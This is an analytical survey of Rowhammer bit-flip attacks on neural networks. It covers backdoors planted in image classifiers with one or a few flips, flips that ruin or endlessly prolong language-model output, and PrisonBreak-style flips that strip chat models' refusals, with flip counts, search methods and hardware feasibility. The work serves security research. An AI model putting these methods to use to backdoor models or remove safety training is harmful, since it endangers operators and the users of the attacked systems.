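*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, which Tol, Islam and colleagues first released in 2021 and published in 2023, started from the memory instead. They hammered 128 MB of DDR3 for 94 minutes and found 381,962 flippable bits, or 356 per million. They then calculated the chance that at least one of the 32,768 pages in that stretch could supply a given set of flips. If a page has n flippable bits among S = 32,768, and the attack needs m particular bits in one page of weights, the chance over N pages is about

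1 − (1 − (n/S) × ((n − 1)/(S − 1)) × … )ᴺ, with m factors in the product

With n = 34, this gives almost 100% for one bit, 3% for two and 0.003% for three. These figures overstate the attacker's chances. The formula counts cells that flip in either direction, although only one direction is useful for each bit, and the average page in the test had about 12 flippable bits, not 34. With six usable cells per page, the chances are over 99% for one bit and about 0.1% for two, so an attacker can still count on only one chosen flip per page.

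The limit is not absolute. Two of the eleven flips in T-BFA's attack on MobileNet-V2 were in the same page, and Rakin and colleagues report producing both. But their search could substitute other bits for any that the memory could not flip, which is not possible with a fixed list of bits.

Tol and colleagues built the limit into the objective. They divide the model's pages into one group per flip, pick the most influential weight in each group, and train those weights and the trigger together. Every 100 steps, they reduce each weight's change to its most significant flipped bit. For example, if training has changed a weight from 1101 to 1010, three bits differ, and the attack keeps only the flip in the second bit from the left, giving 1001. The loss jumps after each reduction, and further training brings it down again.

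The table gives their results for 8-bit models. The first post-attack figure assumes that only the planned bits flip, and the second comes from the hammering phase on DDR4 memory.

| Model | Pages of weights | Flips | ASR, planned / hammered | Clean accuracy, before / planned / hammered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 69 | 10 | 94.6% / 92.7% | 91.8% / 91.2% / 89.0% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 116 | 95 | 91.5% / 89.6% | 92.6% / 91.8% / 89.6% |
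| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,750 | 99 | 95.3% / 93.3% | 93.1% / 93.0% / 90.7% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 5,375 | 1,463 | 72.9% / 71.4% | 73.3% / 70.3% / 68.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 5,750 | 1,475 | 98.2% / 96.2% | 76.1% / 70.6% / 68.9% |

The main result is ten flips among ResNet-20's 2.2 million weight bits. In one place the paper reports a 94% attack success rate and over 91% accuracy for the hammered model, but its detailed results show that those were the planned figures and that the hammered model reached 92.7% and 89.0%. The gap is consistent with unplanned flips. Tol and colleagues reduced these to about four per target page by hammering with seven rows at a time instead of 15, which would still mean about 40 unplanned flips alongside the ten planned ones. Roy and colleagues repeated the attack on three other memory modules in 2026.

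They also calculated how well earlier attacks would work under the same limit, keeping only the most influential flip that the memory could produce in each page. TBT planned 44 flips in ResNet-20 for an ASR of 95.4%, but all 44 were in one page, so only one survived and the ASR fell to 4.7%. Their own method, without the step that reduces each change to one bit, planned 22 flips for an ASR of 99.6%. Only five of those were possible, and the ASR fell to 14.4%.

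The attacker sets the flip counts in the table in advance, so they are not minimums. They cannot exceed the model's number of pages, so a model with 116 pages can take at most 116 flips. This limit gives small models some protection. Tol and colleagues tested a ResNet-32 with one-bit weights, which fills only 65 pages, and 65 flips were not enough to insert the backdoor. However, such a model is less accurate even without an attack.

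Large models occupy many memory pages, but the ImageNet attacks needed well over a thousand bit flips. Tol and colleagues took 0.4 seconds to hammer each row. At that rate, ten flips take about four seconds and 1,475 take about ten minutes.

### A model prepared to fail

Dong and colleagues reduced the number of flips needed to one by assuming that the attacker helps train the model. The attacker might be an employee who trains a company's models, or someone who publishes a model for others to download. The released model classifies images correctly, including a photograph the attacker has chosen, so testing before deployment reveals no problem. Flipping one bit after deployment makes the model misclassify that photograph.

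Their method searches for two models at once. The released model must classify every image correctly, while the flipped model must misclassify only the chosen photograph. A penalty reduces the number of bits that differ between them. The method uses the same technique as TA-LBF to handle bits that can only be 0 or 1.

In simulated attacks on 1,000 photographs for each model, the two versions differed by an average of 1.02 to 1.18 bits, and the method found a working pair for at least 99.5% of the photographs. On the 8-bit ResNet-18, turning the original model into the flipped one would have taken 48 flips. The attacker makes nearly all of these changes beforehand, while able to edit the weights freely.

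One flip is enough because the released model is already very close to misclassifying the chosen photograph. A classifier in effect draws boundaries between classes, and the preparation moves one until it almost touches that photograph. This also helps other attacks, such as T-BFA, which needed 38 flips on the original ResNet-18 and 1.01 on the prepared one.

The method does not extend well to attacking several photographs at once. In an 8-bit VGG-16, attacking one photograph took 1.04 flips and left accuracy at 89.0%, down from 93.6% in the original model. Attacking two took 2.12 flips and left 85.4%, and attacking four took 6.17 and left 75.6%. On ImageNet, an attack on one photograph lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

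Retraining the released model before use is a partial defence. After Dong and colleagues retrained each model on 128 ordinary images, the planned flip still worked in 21% to 51% of cases, depending on the model. Where it failed, an attacker who could search again needed about one to 17 flips on average, depending on the model and the method. A backdoor detector flagged none of the prepared models, as expected, since they do not yet contain any malicious behaviour.

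### One flip in an ordinary model

Two attacks from 2025 each insert a backdoor by flipping one bit in a model that the attacker had no part in training. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents OneFlip, which attacks models with floating-point weights, and *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) presents SOLEFLIP, which attacks quantized models. Both look directly for a suitable weight and flip one of its bits, instead of running a long optimization over many bits.

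A single flip can be enough to create a backdoor because the trigger multiplies its effect. A class's score is a sum of products, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …, where each a is the output of a neuron in the previous layer and each w is a weight. Changing one weight changes the score in proportion to the output of the neuron it multiplies. If that output is small on ordinary images, the flip hardly affects their scores. The attacker then designs a trigger that makes the neuron's output very large, which makes the change in score large too.

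Suppose the neuron's output is 0.5 on an ordinary image and 10 on one with the trigger, and its weight for the target class is 0.07. The exponent bits of 0.07 are 01111011. Flipping the second 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 16, to 1.12. This raises the target class's score by about 0.5 on the ordinary image and by 10.5 on the image with the trigger. If the target class was 8 points behind the leading class on both images, the network changes its answer only for the image with the trigger. Before the flip, the neuron contributed only 0.7 to the target class's score on that image.

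In their conference slides, Li and colleagues rule out the top exponent bit, because flipping it breaks the model, and the mantissa bits, because flipping them changes the weight too little. That leaves the other seven exponent bits.

Counting the positive weights that one flip can raise to between 1 and 2 gives a rough idea of how many bits qualify. The exponent of such a weight must have exactly one 0 below the top bit, which is true of weights from 0.5 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.5, from 0.0625 to 0.125, from 0.0039 to 0.0078, and in a few ranges closer to zero. In a ResNet-18, each class's score uses 512 weights. If they follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 13% of them qualify, or 67 bits per class. Not all of these would make a good backdoor, since the attacker also needs a neuron that a trigger can activate strongly and that ordinary images barely activate.

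Even so, having a choice of bits makes the attack far easier in real memory. At the flip density that Abumandour and colleagues measured, an attacker who can use any of 67 bits would find a suitable page about every 3 MiB. An attacker who needs one fixed bit, as in a model prepared by Dong and colleagues' method, would find one about every 210 MiB. Even in the sparsest module that Roy and colleagues profiled, the attacker with 67 usable bits would find a suitable page about every 50 MiB.

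Li and colleagues tested OneFlip on four image datasets, including ImageNet and a collection of traffic signs, and several kinds of network, including a vision transformer, a newer design than the ResNets and VGGs. The average attack success rate was 99.6%, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.06%. According to the security site CISO2CISO, the researchers demonstrated the attack on 16 GB of Samsung DDR3 memory and 8 GB of Hynix DDR4. Roy and colleagues also included OneFlip in their 2026 tests.

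Collateral flips threaten this attack more than they would one on an 8-bit model. Hong and colleagues estimate that a random flip in a floating-point VGG-16 model has a 1.32% chance of reducing its accuracy by more than a tenth. At that rate, four collateral flips would reveal the backdoor about 5% of the time, and 30 would reveal it about a third of the time.

SOLEFLIP makes a smaller change, since flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight adds only about the size of the layer's largest weight. If that is 0.5, the trigger must drive the neuron to about 16 to close the same 8-point gap. But the flip can raise any negative weight, so roughly half of the weights behind a class's score are candidates.

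According to Papernotes, a site that summarises research papers, SOLEFLIP had an average ASR of 98.9% on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of photographed house numbers, with no loss of clean accuracy. Part of such a rate may come from the trigger rather than the flip, since ProFlip's triggers already had an ASR of 44% to 85% on unmodified models.

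## Flips that ruin or prolong a language model's output, 2024 to 2026

Many of the language models that researchers have attacked since 2024 needed fewer chosen flips than a typical 8-bit classifier, despite having far more weights. The largest models in the classifier experiments had about 138 million weights, while language models have billions.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to its input for the next step, so an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Researchers often measure the damage with MMLU, a set of four-choice questions on 57 subjects, or with perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. A perplexity of 12 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens.

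### Three flips among eight billion weights

In *AttentionBreaker*, first released in 2024, Das and colleagues (2025) simulated three bit flips in an 8-bit Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The flips lowered its MMLU score from 67.3% to zero and raised its perplexity from about 12 to 470,000. Guessing would score 25%, so a score of zero means that the model no longer gave usable answers.

The search first scores each weight by a mix of its size and its gradient, then flips the top bits of the highest-scoring weights in each layer and ranks the layers by the damage. In the Llama model, the five most sensitive layers held about 210 million weights, and flipping bits in 5,872 weights in one layer wrecked the model. An evolutionary algorithm then discarded weights at random, kept the sets that did the most damage per flip, and repeated this until three weights were left. Scoring the weights by size alone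 led to the same three bits.

Storing the weights in four bits raised the number of flips needed in all three models that Das and colleagues tested in both formats. The number rose from 3 to 28 in the Llama model, from 4 to 9 in the smaller Phi-3-mini, and from 15 to 53 in LLaVA, which answers questions about images. BitNet, whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, took 45,811 flips, but it scored only 22.1% on MMLU before the attack, so it had little ability to lose.

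### One flip

In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), who later wrote *TFL*, lowered the number of flips needed to one. They attacked seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights and measured accuracy on MMLU and on SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They counted an attack as successful if accuracy fell below chance.

With weights in BF16, a 16-bit float with the same eight exponent bits as a 32-bit float, one flip was enough in all 14 combinations of model and test. With 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11, and the other three took 3, 5 and 7 flips. When the search could also target the few parameters that the 8-bit models kept in BF16, one flip was again enough in all 14.

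These results are simulated and favour the attacker. Each is the best of three runs, measured on only 100 examples. The damage carried over to other tests, though less completely in some cases. A flip chosen on MMLU lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 89% to zero on SST-2, but only from 79% to 32% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* that flipping a single bit on a real machine cut a 4-bit model's accuracy from 73.5% to zero, and that the flip took as little as 31.7 seconds. The model had 1.5 billion weights and was stored as a .gguf file, a format that packs a whole quantized model into one file.

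The hardware result is doubtful. Yan and colleagues give a rate of 464 memory accesses per second, or about 30 in a 64-millisecond refresh interval. Even the weakest LPDDR4 chip in the earlier threshold tests needed 4,800 activations of each neighbouring row to flip a bit. Either the figure counts something other than accesses, or Rowhammer did not cause the flip. Their test of the chosen bits also used "500-bit flip units", so it is unclear how much of the damage came from one bit. The evidence that a single flip can ruin a language model therefore comes from simulations.

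### Choosing bits without data

Galil and colleagues asked how much damage an attacker could do without running the model. Their simplest method flips the sign bits of the largest weights. A stronger version runs the model forwards and backwards once on random input to estimate which of the large weights matter most. They tested both methods in simulation on three models that write out their reasoning, scoring the models on 50 mathematics problems.

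The number of flips needed depended heavily on which layers were searched. In Qwen3-4B, 30 flips in the first five blocks (the repeated groups of layers that make up the model) removed only 2.3% of the accuracy, while 14 flips chosen from all layers reduced it to zero. In Nemotron Nano, which has eight billion weights, 32 flips in the first five blocks were enough to ruin the output, but it took 87 flips chosen from all layers to remove 93% of the accuracy. An attacker who can't run the model has no obvious way to know which search will work better.

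| Attack | Model | Weights stored as | Flips | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 8-bit integers | 3 | MMLU | 67.3% → 0% |
| Das and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 4-bit values | 28 | MMLU | 60.3% → 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | BF16 | 1 | MMLU | 77% → 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 8-bit integers | 1 | MMLU | 79% → 8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Gemma3-12B | 8-bit integers | 5 | MMLU | 64% → 4% |
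| Galil and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | floats | 2 | Mathematics | 78% → 0% |
| Galil and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | floats | 14 | Mathematics | 86% → 0% |
| Galil and colleagues | Nemotron Nano 8B | floats | 32 | Mathematics | 94% → 0% |

These counts are for sign bits. When Galil and colleagues instead flipped the top exponent bit of a chosen weight in the first five blocks, a single flip reduced each of the three models' scores to zero.

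Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Hands*, assume that the attacker has neither the victim's weights nor its data, and cannot compute gradients. The attacker needs a public model with the same architecture and any public text to run through it. The attacker searches the public model for vulnerable positions, then flips the bits at those positions in the victim. Avoiding gradients also saves memory, since computing them for Llama-3-8B takes about 68 GB, compared with 16 GB for the weights alone.

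This should work best when the victim is a retrained version of the public model, because retraining usually changes most weights only slightly. A model with the same architecture but trained from scratch would probably have its vulnerable weights elsewhere.

### Why so few flips can be enough

As in the one-flip backdoors, the effect of changing a weight is proportional to the activation, which is the value the weight multiplies. In a language model most activations are small, but a few are very large. Changing a weight by 0.1 shifts the layer's result by 0.05 if the activation is 0.5, and by 50 if it is 500.

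Almalky and colleagues use these outliers to find their targets. They first look for the layer that most changes the spread of the activations, which is the second layer in Llama-2-7B. Within that layer, they score each weight by its size times the overall size of the activations it multiplies. They then test the top candidates one at a time.

Other searches found critical bits in similar places. In Llama-3.1-8B, Guo and colleagues found many of them in the second block's down-projection, a matrix that carries the results of a block's internal calculation back to the rest of the model. The two flips that ruined Qwen3-30B-A3B were also in down-projections in early blocks. Protecting one such matrix would not be enough, because when Guo and colleagues excluded the Llama matrix from their search, they still found 18 bits, mostly in the first block, that could each ruin the model.

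A single flip can also have a large effect by changing an exponent bit. In BF16, as in a 32-bit float, setting the top exponent bit multiplies a typical weight by 2¹²⁸. In FP16, the other common 16-bit format, the exponent has only five bits, so the factor is 65,536 and 0.5 becomes 32,768. Values this large can stop the program with a numerical error. When Guo and colleagues ran a version of the 2019 search on 32-bit weights, it stopped this way after four flips, with accuracy still at 73%.

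A flip can ruin a model without producing a huge weight. *SBFA* accepts a flip only if the new value stays within the range of the other weights in its layer. If that range is −1 to 1, the search rejects a flip that turns 0.5 into 32,768 but allows the sign flip that turns it into −0.5. It then ranks weights by the size of the gradient times the largest allowed change, and tries the top 100. Single flips chosen this way still ruined every BF16 model tested.

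Damage also spreads from token to token, because a language model draws on its internal record of earlier tokens to produce each new one. Damage done while reading a question therefore reaches the whole answer. Galil and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. In one test, the damaged expert helped to read the question but took no part in writing the first several tokens of the answer, yet the answer was gibberish from the start.

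### Most bits do almost nothing

Random flips in 8-bit weights have much less effect. *Rotated Robustness* reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, in which each bit of the main weight matrices had a 0.03% chance of flipping. Those matrices hold about 85 million weights, so each trial flipped roughly 200,000 bits. Perplexity stayed near normal in most trials, passed 100 in 26 (5.2%), and reached 6,442 in the worst.

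Further tests traced such failures to single bits. If every failure came from just one bit, the formula for random flips implies roughly 180 dangerous bits among some 680 million, given a failure rate of 5.2% when each bit has a 0.03% chance of flipping. An attacker flipping bits at random would need about 2.6 million flips for an even chance of hitting a dangerous one, although that many flips might do serious damage in other ways first.

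Larger 8-bit models show a similar gap between random and chosen flips. Das and colleagues list 960 million as the number of random flips needed to match the damage that three chosen flips did to Llama-3-8B. Elsewhere they put it at about 0.1% of the bits, which would be closer to 70 million. Sign bits show much the same gap. After 100 random sign flips, Nemotron Nano still scored 92% and Qwen3-4B scored 80%.

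A few random flips can sharply lower a floating-point model's score if they can hit exponent bits. In one of the tests by Galil and colleagues, a single random exponent flip lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's score to 6%. One of the 16 bits in a BF16 weight is the top exponent bit, so 11 random flips have about an even chance of hitting at least one top exponent bit. As with image classifiers, quantization protects a language model mainly against an attacker who can't choose which bits to flip.

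Even bits picked by a search method often do little damage when flipped alone. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) simulated single-bit flips in three models with 8-bit weights, testing the 64 highest-ranked bits from each of five search methods. The table shows how many of the 64 raised perplexity to at least 1,000.

| Search method | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
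|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weights, no data (Galil and colleagues) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One pass on random input (Galil and colleagues) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| *Invisible Hands* (Almalky and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *AttentionBreaker* (Das and colleagues) | 61 | 48 | 0 |
| Progressive bit search, 2019 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

The number format may explain why choosing the largest weights worked so poorly here. Flipping the sign of a float changes it by twice its size, so the largest weights are the natural targets. But when 8-bit integer weights share a scale, flipping the top bit of any one of them changes it by the same amount, so a weight's size is a poor guide to how much a flip will change it.

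The apparent damage from a flip also depends on how answers are scored. Of the 64 *AttentionBreaker* bits in Llama-2-7B, 63 reduced the model's MMLU accuracy by 10% to 50% of its original value. That original accuracy was only 47.1%, so a 47% loss brings it down to the 25% expected from guessing. Most of these flips also made the model's most likely output something other than an answer letter on at least 90% of the questions. The near-zero scores in other papers may therefore reflect stricter marking of unusable answers as much as more damaging flips.

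Wang and colleagues also found support for the idea behind *Invisible Hands*, that an attacker can find the bits in one model and flip them in a related one. They flipped the same bits, without a new search, in three models that answer questions about images and use Llama-2-7B as their language component. Flipping all 64 bits chosen by *AttentionBreaker* at least halved each model's accuracy.

### Wrong answers in readable text

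Gibberish output reveals an attack, so Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SilentStriker*, tried to make a model give wrong answers in readable text. After their attack, a Llama model named Mauna Kea as the world's tallest mountain in an ordinary English sentence.

Xu and colleagues take the model's original answers and pick out the words that carry the content, such as "Everest" and "Himalayas". Their search lowers the probability of those words while keeping perplexity low, and leaves words such as "the" and "in" alone. Lowering the probability of the whole correct answer would conflict with keeping perplexity low, because perplexity rises whenever the model finds the correct text less likely. The search needs only two sample questions.

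They simulated 50 flips in five models with 8-bit weights. The table shows the effect of each aim on Llama-3.1-8B, tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored naturalness out of 100.

| Aim of the 50 flips | Correct answers | Naturalness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 65.7% | 66.0 | 19.5 |
| Suppress key words only | 0.0% | 8.5 | 22,000 |
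| Keep perplexity low only | 63.1% | 65.2 | 14.1 |
| Both | 7.6% | 63.0 | 60.4 |

The attack needs fewer than 50 flips, since accuracy fell sharply at 20 and changed little between 20 and 60. With 4-bit floating-point weights, accuracy dropped at 40 flips, and the main experiments used 100. The true minimum could be lower, because the search flips ten bits in each round and so can only test multiples of ten. Choosing 20 or 50 bits in a single round did not work, which suggests that later flips depend on the damage done by earlier ones.

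The second aim therefore seems to raise the number of flips needed in similar 8-bit models from between one and three to about 20, although part of the gap comes from the search method. "Readable" is also a generous description, because GPT-4o had instructions to be "tolerant" and could give a score of 60 to 80 to text with clear errors or no meaning, as long as some of it was recognisable. A user might therefore still notice something wrong with output that scored 63.

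Bit flips that remove a model's refusals have a different second aim, to leave its ordinary answers intact.

### Answers that never end

Some attacks try to waste the operator's computing time. A language model stops writing when it picks a special end token, so suppressing this token makes answers longer. The operator and all its users bear the cost, whereas someone who sends a prompt designed to produce a long answer usually pays for it themselves.

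An attack counts as successful here if an answer reaches the maximum length set for the experiment. "Endless" generation therefore stops at that limit, and a service with a low limit would lose less.

In the February 2026 version of *BitHydra*, one to four flips caused endless generation in all ten models tested, which had 1.5 to 16 billion weights. In Llama-3-8B, one flip made the output for every test prompt reach the length limit.

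The attack changes only the row of weights that computes the end token's score. At each step, the model turns its scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Lowering the end token's score by d therefore divides the odds of stopping by eᵈ. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of stopping once its answer is complete, or odds of 9 to 1. If a flip lowers the end token's score by 10, the odds fall by a factor of about 22,000, to roughly 1 to 2,400. The model will then probably write hundreds or thousands more tokens, even if the odds without the flip would be 9 to 1 at every step.

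One flip can lengthen a model's answers if the weight it changes multiplies an activation that is large and has the same sign at nearly every step. The search handles the constraint that each bit must be 0 or 1 in the same way as the single-photograph attack by Bai and colleagues. It then tries the most promising flips on the model and keeps the one that lengthens the answers most.

The scores of all the other tokens stay the same, so their relative probabilities do too. The text should therefore read normally up to the point where the model would have stopped. Anything after that may not make sense, because the response was already complete.

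Confining the flips to one row of weights makes the search much smaller, but could make the attack harder in real memory. In Llama-3-8B, the row has 4,096 weights, which at 8 bits each fill one memory page or parts of two, and an attacker can rarely flip more than one chosen bit in a physical page. *BitHydra* assumes that Rowhammer can make the flips precisely.

The Groundhog attack, released in August 2026, has the same goal and drives mixture-of-experts models into endless generation.

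### Does a larger model need more flips?

These studies show no sign that larger models take more chosen flips to ruin. Guo and colleagues needed only one flip in BF16 models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. They tested 100 candidate bits in each model and counted those that could each ruin it on MMLU. They found 53 in Qwen3-1.7B, 15 in the 4-billion version, 38 in the 8-billion version and 40 in the 14-billion version. The search took about 18 minutes for the largest model and 12 for the smallest.

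Galil and colleagues needed the fewest flips in their largest model. *SilentStriker*'s 50 flips worked on 8-bit models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Gemma-2-2B, the smallest of the three models Wang and colleagues tested, was the hardest to damage. They suggest it may have fewer extreme activations, but have not tested this.

Yan and colleagues report the opposite, that larger models are more robust. After 5,000 flips, a model with 1.5 billion weights scored 4.8%, while one with 70 billion still scored 58.4%. A few chosen flips can ruin models of many sizes, so the larger model's score suggests that most of the 5,000 bits were not individually chosen. The larger model also had far fewer flips per weight. A 7-billion-weight model with 500 flips, the same number per weight as the 70-billion model with 5,000, scored 40.7%, much closer to the 70-billion model's 58.4%.

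A larger model can therefore withstand more unselected flips, but it also gives an attacker more weights to search for a critical one. These studies tested individually chosen flips in models with up to 32 billion weights (QwQ-32B), while many of the largest models in use have hundreds of billions.

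## Flips that remove refusals or change chosen answers, 2024 to 2026

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is any way around that training, usually a cleverly worded prompt. Bit flips can have the same effect by changing the model itself, so that it answers harmful requests from every user, whatever the wording. A related attack leaves the refusals alone and changes the model's answer to one or two chosen questions. In both attacks the model must otherwise keep working, so the attacker can't use the single flips that turn all of its output into gibberish.

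### Who decides that an attack has worked

For refusals, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that the attacked model answers. The usual test is HarmBench, a public set of such requests, with a second language model judging whether each answer is harmful. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 159 of these requests, so each harmful answer adds about 0.6 percentage points to a model's ASR. Before any flips, the models' ASRs ranged from 1.3% to 18.2%.

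HarmBench's judge labelled many answers harmful even when a simpler attack had left models repeating the word "sure", probably because the models had not refused. A high attack success rate therefore means little unless the model still writes sensible text.

Judges also disagree about which answers are harmful. Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2025) used three judges in *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks*. On one unattacked version of Llama-3-8B, two judges labelled 3.1% and 3.8% of the answers harmful, while the third labelled 59.7% harmful. After changes to five weights in a 4-bit version, the three rates were 16.4%, 41.5% and 71.1%.

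Coalson and colleagues checked whether the model still worked by running shortened versions of standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Zahran and colleagues report only the attack success rate, so their results don't show how much the flips reduced the model's ability on ordinary tasks.

### *PrisonBreak*: 5 to 25 flips

*PrisonBreak* searches for flips that make a model more likely to give a full answer to a harmful request, and rejects any flip that makes ordinary answers much worse. It tested ten models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, stored as 16-bit floats (FP16). The table shows eight of them, with flips simulated in software.

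| Model | Flips | ASR before → after | Change in ordinary accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B v1.3 | 5 | 12.0% → 94.3% | −1.3 |
| Vicuna-13B v1.5 | 20 | 10.7% → 90.6% | −4.1 |
| Llama2-7B | 25 | 1.3% → 86.8% | −1.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 20 | 6.3% → 86.8% | +0.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 18 | 8.2% → 98.1% | −2.6 |
| Tulu3-8B | 13 | 8.2% → 86.8% | −1.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 25 | 9.4% → 80.5% | −4.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 25 | 13.8% → 93.1% | −1.0 |

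Across all ten models, the attack took 18 flips on average, reached an ASR of 89.6% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.3 points. Accuracy in school mathematics fell more, by 5.6 points on average and by 12 in Llama2-13B. A simpler search without the check on ordinary answers took 11 flips on average, but it lowered accuracy by 15.5 points and reached an ASR of only 67.3%, and the answers full of "sure" inflated even that figure.

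The attack success rate rises unevenly with the number of flips. In Llama2-7B, it jumped at the sixth flip, then reached 62.9% at the tenth and 86.8% at the 25th. The last five flips added no more than five percentage points. In Vicuna-7B v1.3, the rate stopped rising after five flips.

Size made no clear difference, since the 70-billion-weight model needed fewer flips than the one with 1.5 billion. Coalson and colleagues think safety training matters more. Vicuna's developers trained it only to imitate example answers, while the other models were trained further on human preferences. Vicuna-7B v1.5 and Llama2-7B were built from the same pre-trained model, and Vicuna needed 12 flips while Llama2 needed 25. But that is a single pair, and extra safety training that forces an attacker to flip only 13 more bits is a weak defence.

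An attacker without the exact weights can sometimes use a related model to find which bits to flip. Flips chosen on an earlier training stage of Tulu3-8B gave the finished model an attack success rate (ASR) of 70.4%, and flips chosen on Vicuna-7B v1.5 gave Llama2-7B an ASR of 49.1%. Between two Vicuna versions with different pre-training, the ASR was 19.5%, barely above the target's 18.2% without an attack.

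### Whether real memory could supply those flips

The chosen flips are all in different weights, and each changes one of the three highest exponent bits from 0 to 1. An earlier version of *PrisonBreak* estimated how often a DDR4 module could produce all of them. Coalson and colleagues took the flip densities of real modules, placed flippable bits at random at each density, and checked whether every planned flip had a suitable cell. They repeated this 100,000 times. The table shows how often all of the flips were possible.

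| Model and planned flips | 20 per million | 5.4 per million | 3.1 per million | 1.5 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B v1.3, 5 flips | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 38.1% |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5, 12 flips | 100% | 93.5% | 59.8% | 0% |
| Llama3-8B, 20 flips | 100% | 94.7% | 63.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2-7B, 25 flips | 100% | 93.5% | 56.1% | 0% |
| Llama2-7B, 25 flips | 100% | 19.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Abumandour and colleagues measured 37.4 flippable bits per million in server memory, enough for any of these sets. Roy and colleagues found roughly 2.3 per million in an SK Hynix module, which is in the range where flippable bits become too sparse for most of the sets.

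The number of flips an attack needs is a poor predictor of whether they will all be available. At 3.1 per million, the result for Vicuna-7B v1.3 implies that each of its five bits was available about 99% of the time. If bits were independent and equally easy to find, the 25 bits for Llama2-7B would all be available about 83% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.4%. Many of that model's bits are at the same position within their pages, so the attacker needs several physical pages that each have a flippable cell at that position.

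An attacker who maps the memory first can avoid this problem by searching only among bits that the module can flip. Coalson and colleagues tried this on three models, using modules with 1.5 and 0.4 flippable bits per million, where the fixed sets almost never matched the flippable bits. The attack success rate was between 78.6% and 94.3%, still with no more than 25 flips. As with *DeepHammer*, a shortage of flippable bits hinders an attack that uses a fixed list much more than one that searches flexibly.

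These estimates assume that every planned flip succeeds and that no collateral flips occur. A later version of the paper added a test on real hardware, an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card with ECC switched off. Hammering flipped ten bits, but only two of those flips could set the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight. The attack reused those two cells and reached an attack success rate of 69% to 91% on five models.

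In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) removed refusals from two small models with electromagnetic pulses instead of Rowhammer. Their attack needs physical access to the device, and they do not measure it in flips.

### Four number formats

*PrisonBreak* relies heavily on the oversized weights that exponent flips create. When Coalson and colleagues forced every weight back into its layer's original range before each answer, the average attack success rate across three models fell from 87.2% to 9.6%, about the level before the attack. When they searched again for flips that kept the weights within that range, the rate rose to 70.2%.

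Integer formats always impose a similar limit, because no flip can take a weight outside its group's range. *PrisonBreak* reached an ASR of only 36.5% on an 8-bit integer version of Vicuna-7B v1.3, compared with 89% to 93% on the floating-point versions.

Zahran and colleagues tested this more fully by attacking three models in FP16, in 8-bit and 4-bit integers (INT8 and INT4), and in FP8, an 8-bit float with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. They simulated 150 flips, one at a time, and measured the ASR as the flips accumulated. These rates come from HarmBench's own judge.

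| Model | Format | 0 flips | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | FP16 | 13.2% | 58.5% | 86.8% | 84.9% | 83.6% | 84.9% |
| | FP8 | 14.5% | 5.7% | 13.2% | 29.6% | 37.7% | 57.2% |
| | INT8 | 17.6% | 13.2% | 51.6% | 71.1% | 81.1% | 86.2% |
| | INT4 | 16.4% | 20.1% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 84.3% | 84.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | FP16 | 4.4% | 13.2% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 89.3% | 93.1% |
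| | FP8 | 3.8% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| | INT8 | 5.0% | 27.0% | 25.8% | 44.0% | 59.1% | 74.2% |
| | INT4 | 6.3% | 29.6% | 41.5% | 82.4% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | FP16 | 5.7% | 37.7% | 91.8% | 93.1% | 88.1% | 86.8% |
| | FP8 | 5.0% | 8.2% | 17.0% | 25.2% | 47.8% | 66.7% |
| | INT8 | 5.7% | 17.6% | 32.1% | 68.6% | 79.2% | 79.9% |
| | INT4 | 8.2% | 78.0% | 80.5% | 83.0% | 76.1% | 81.1% |

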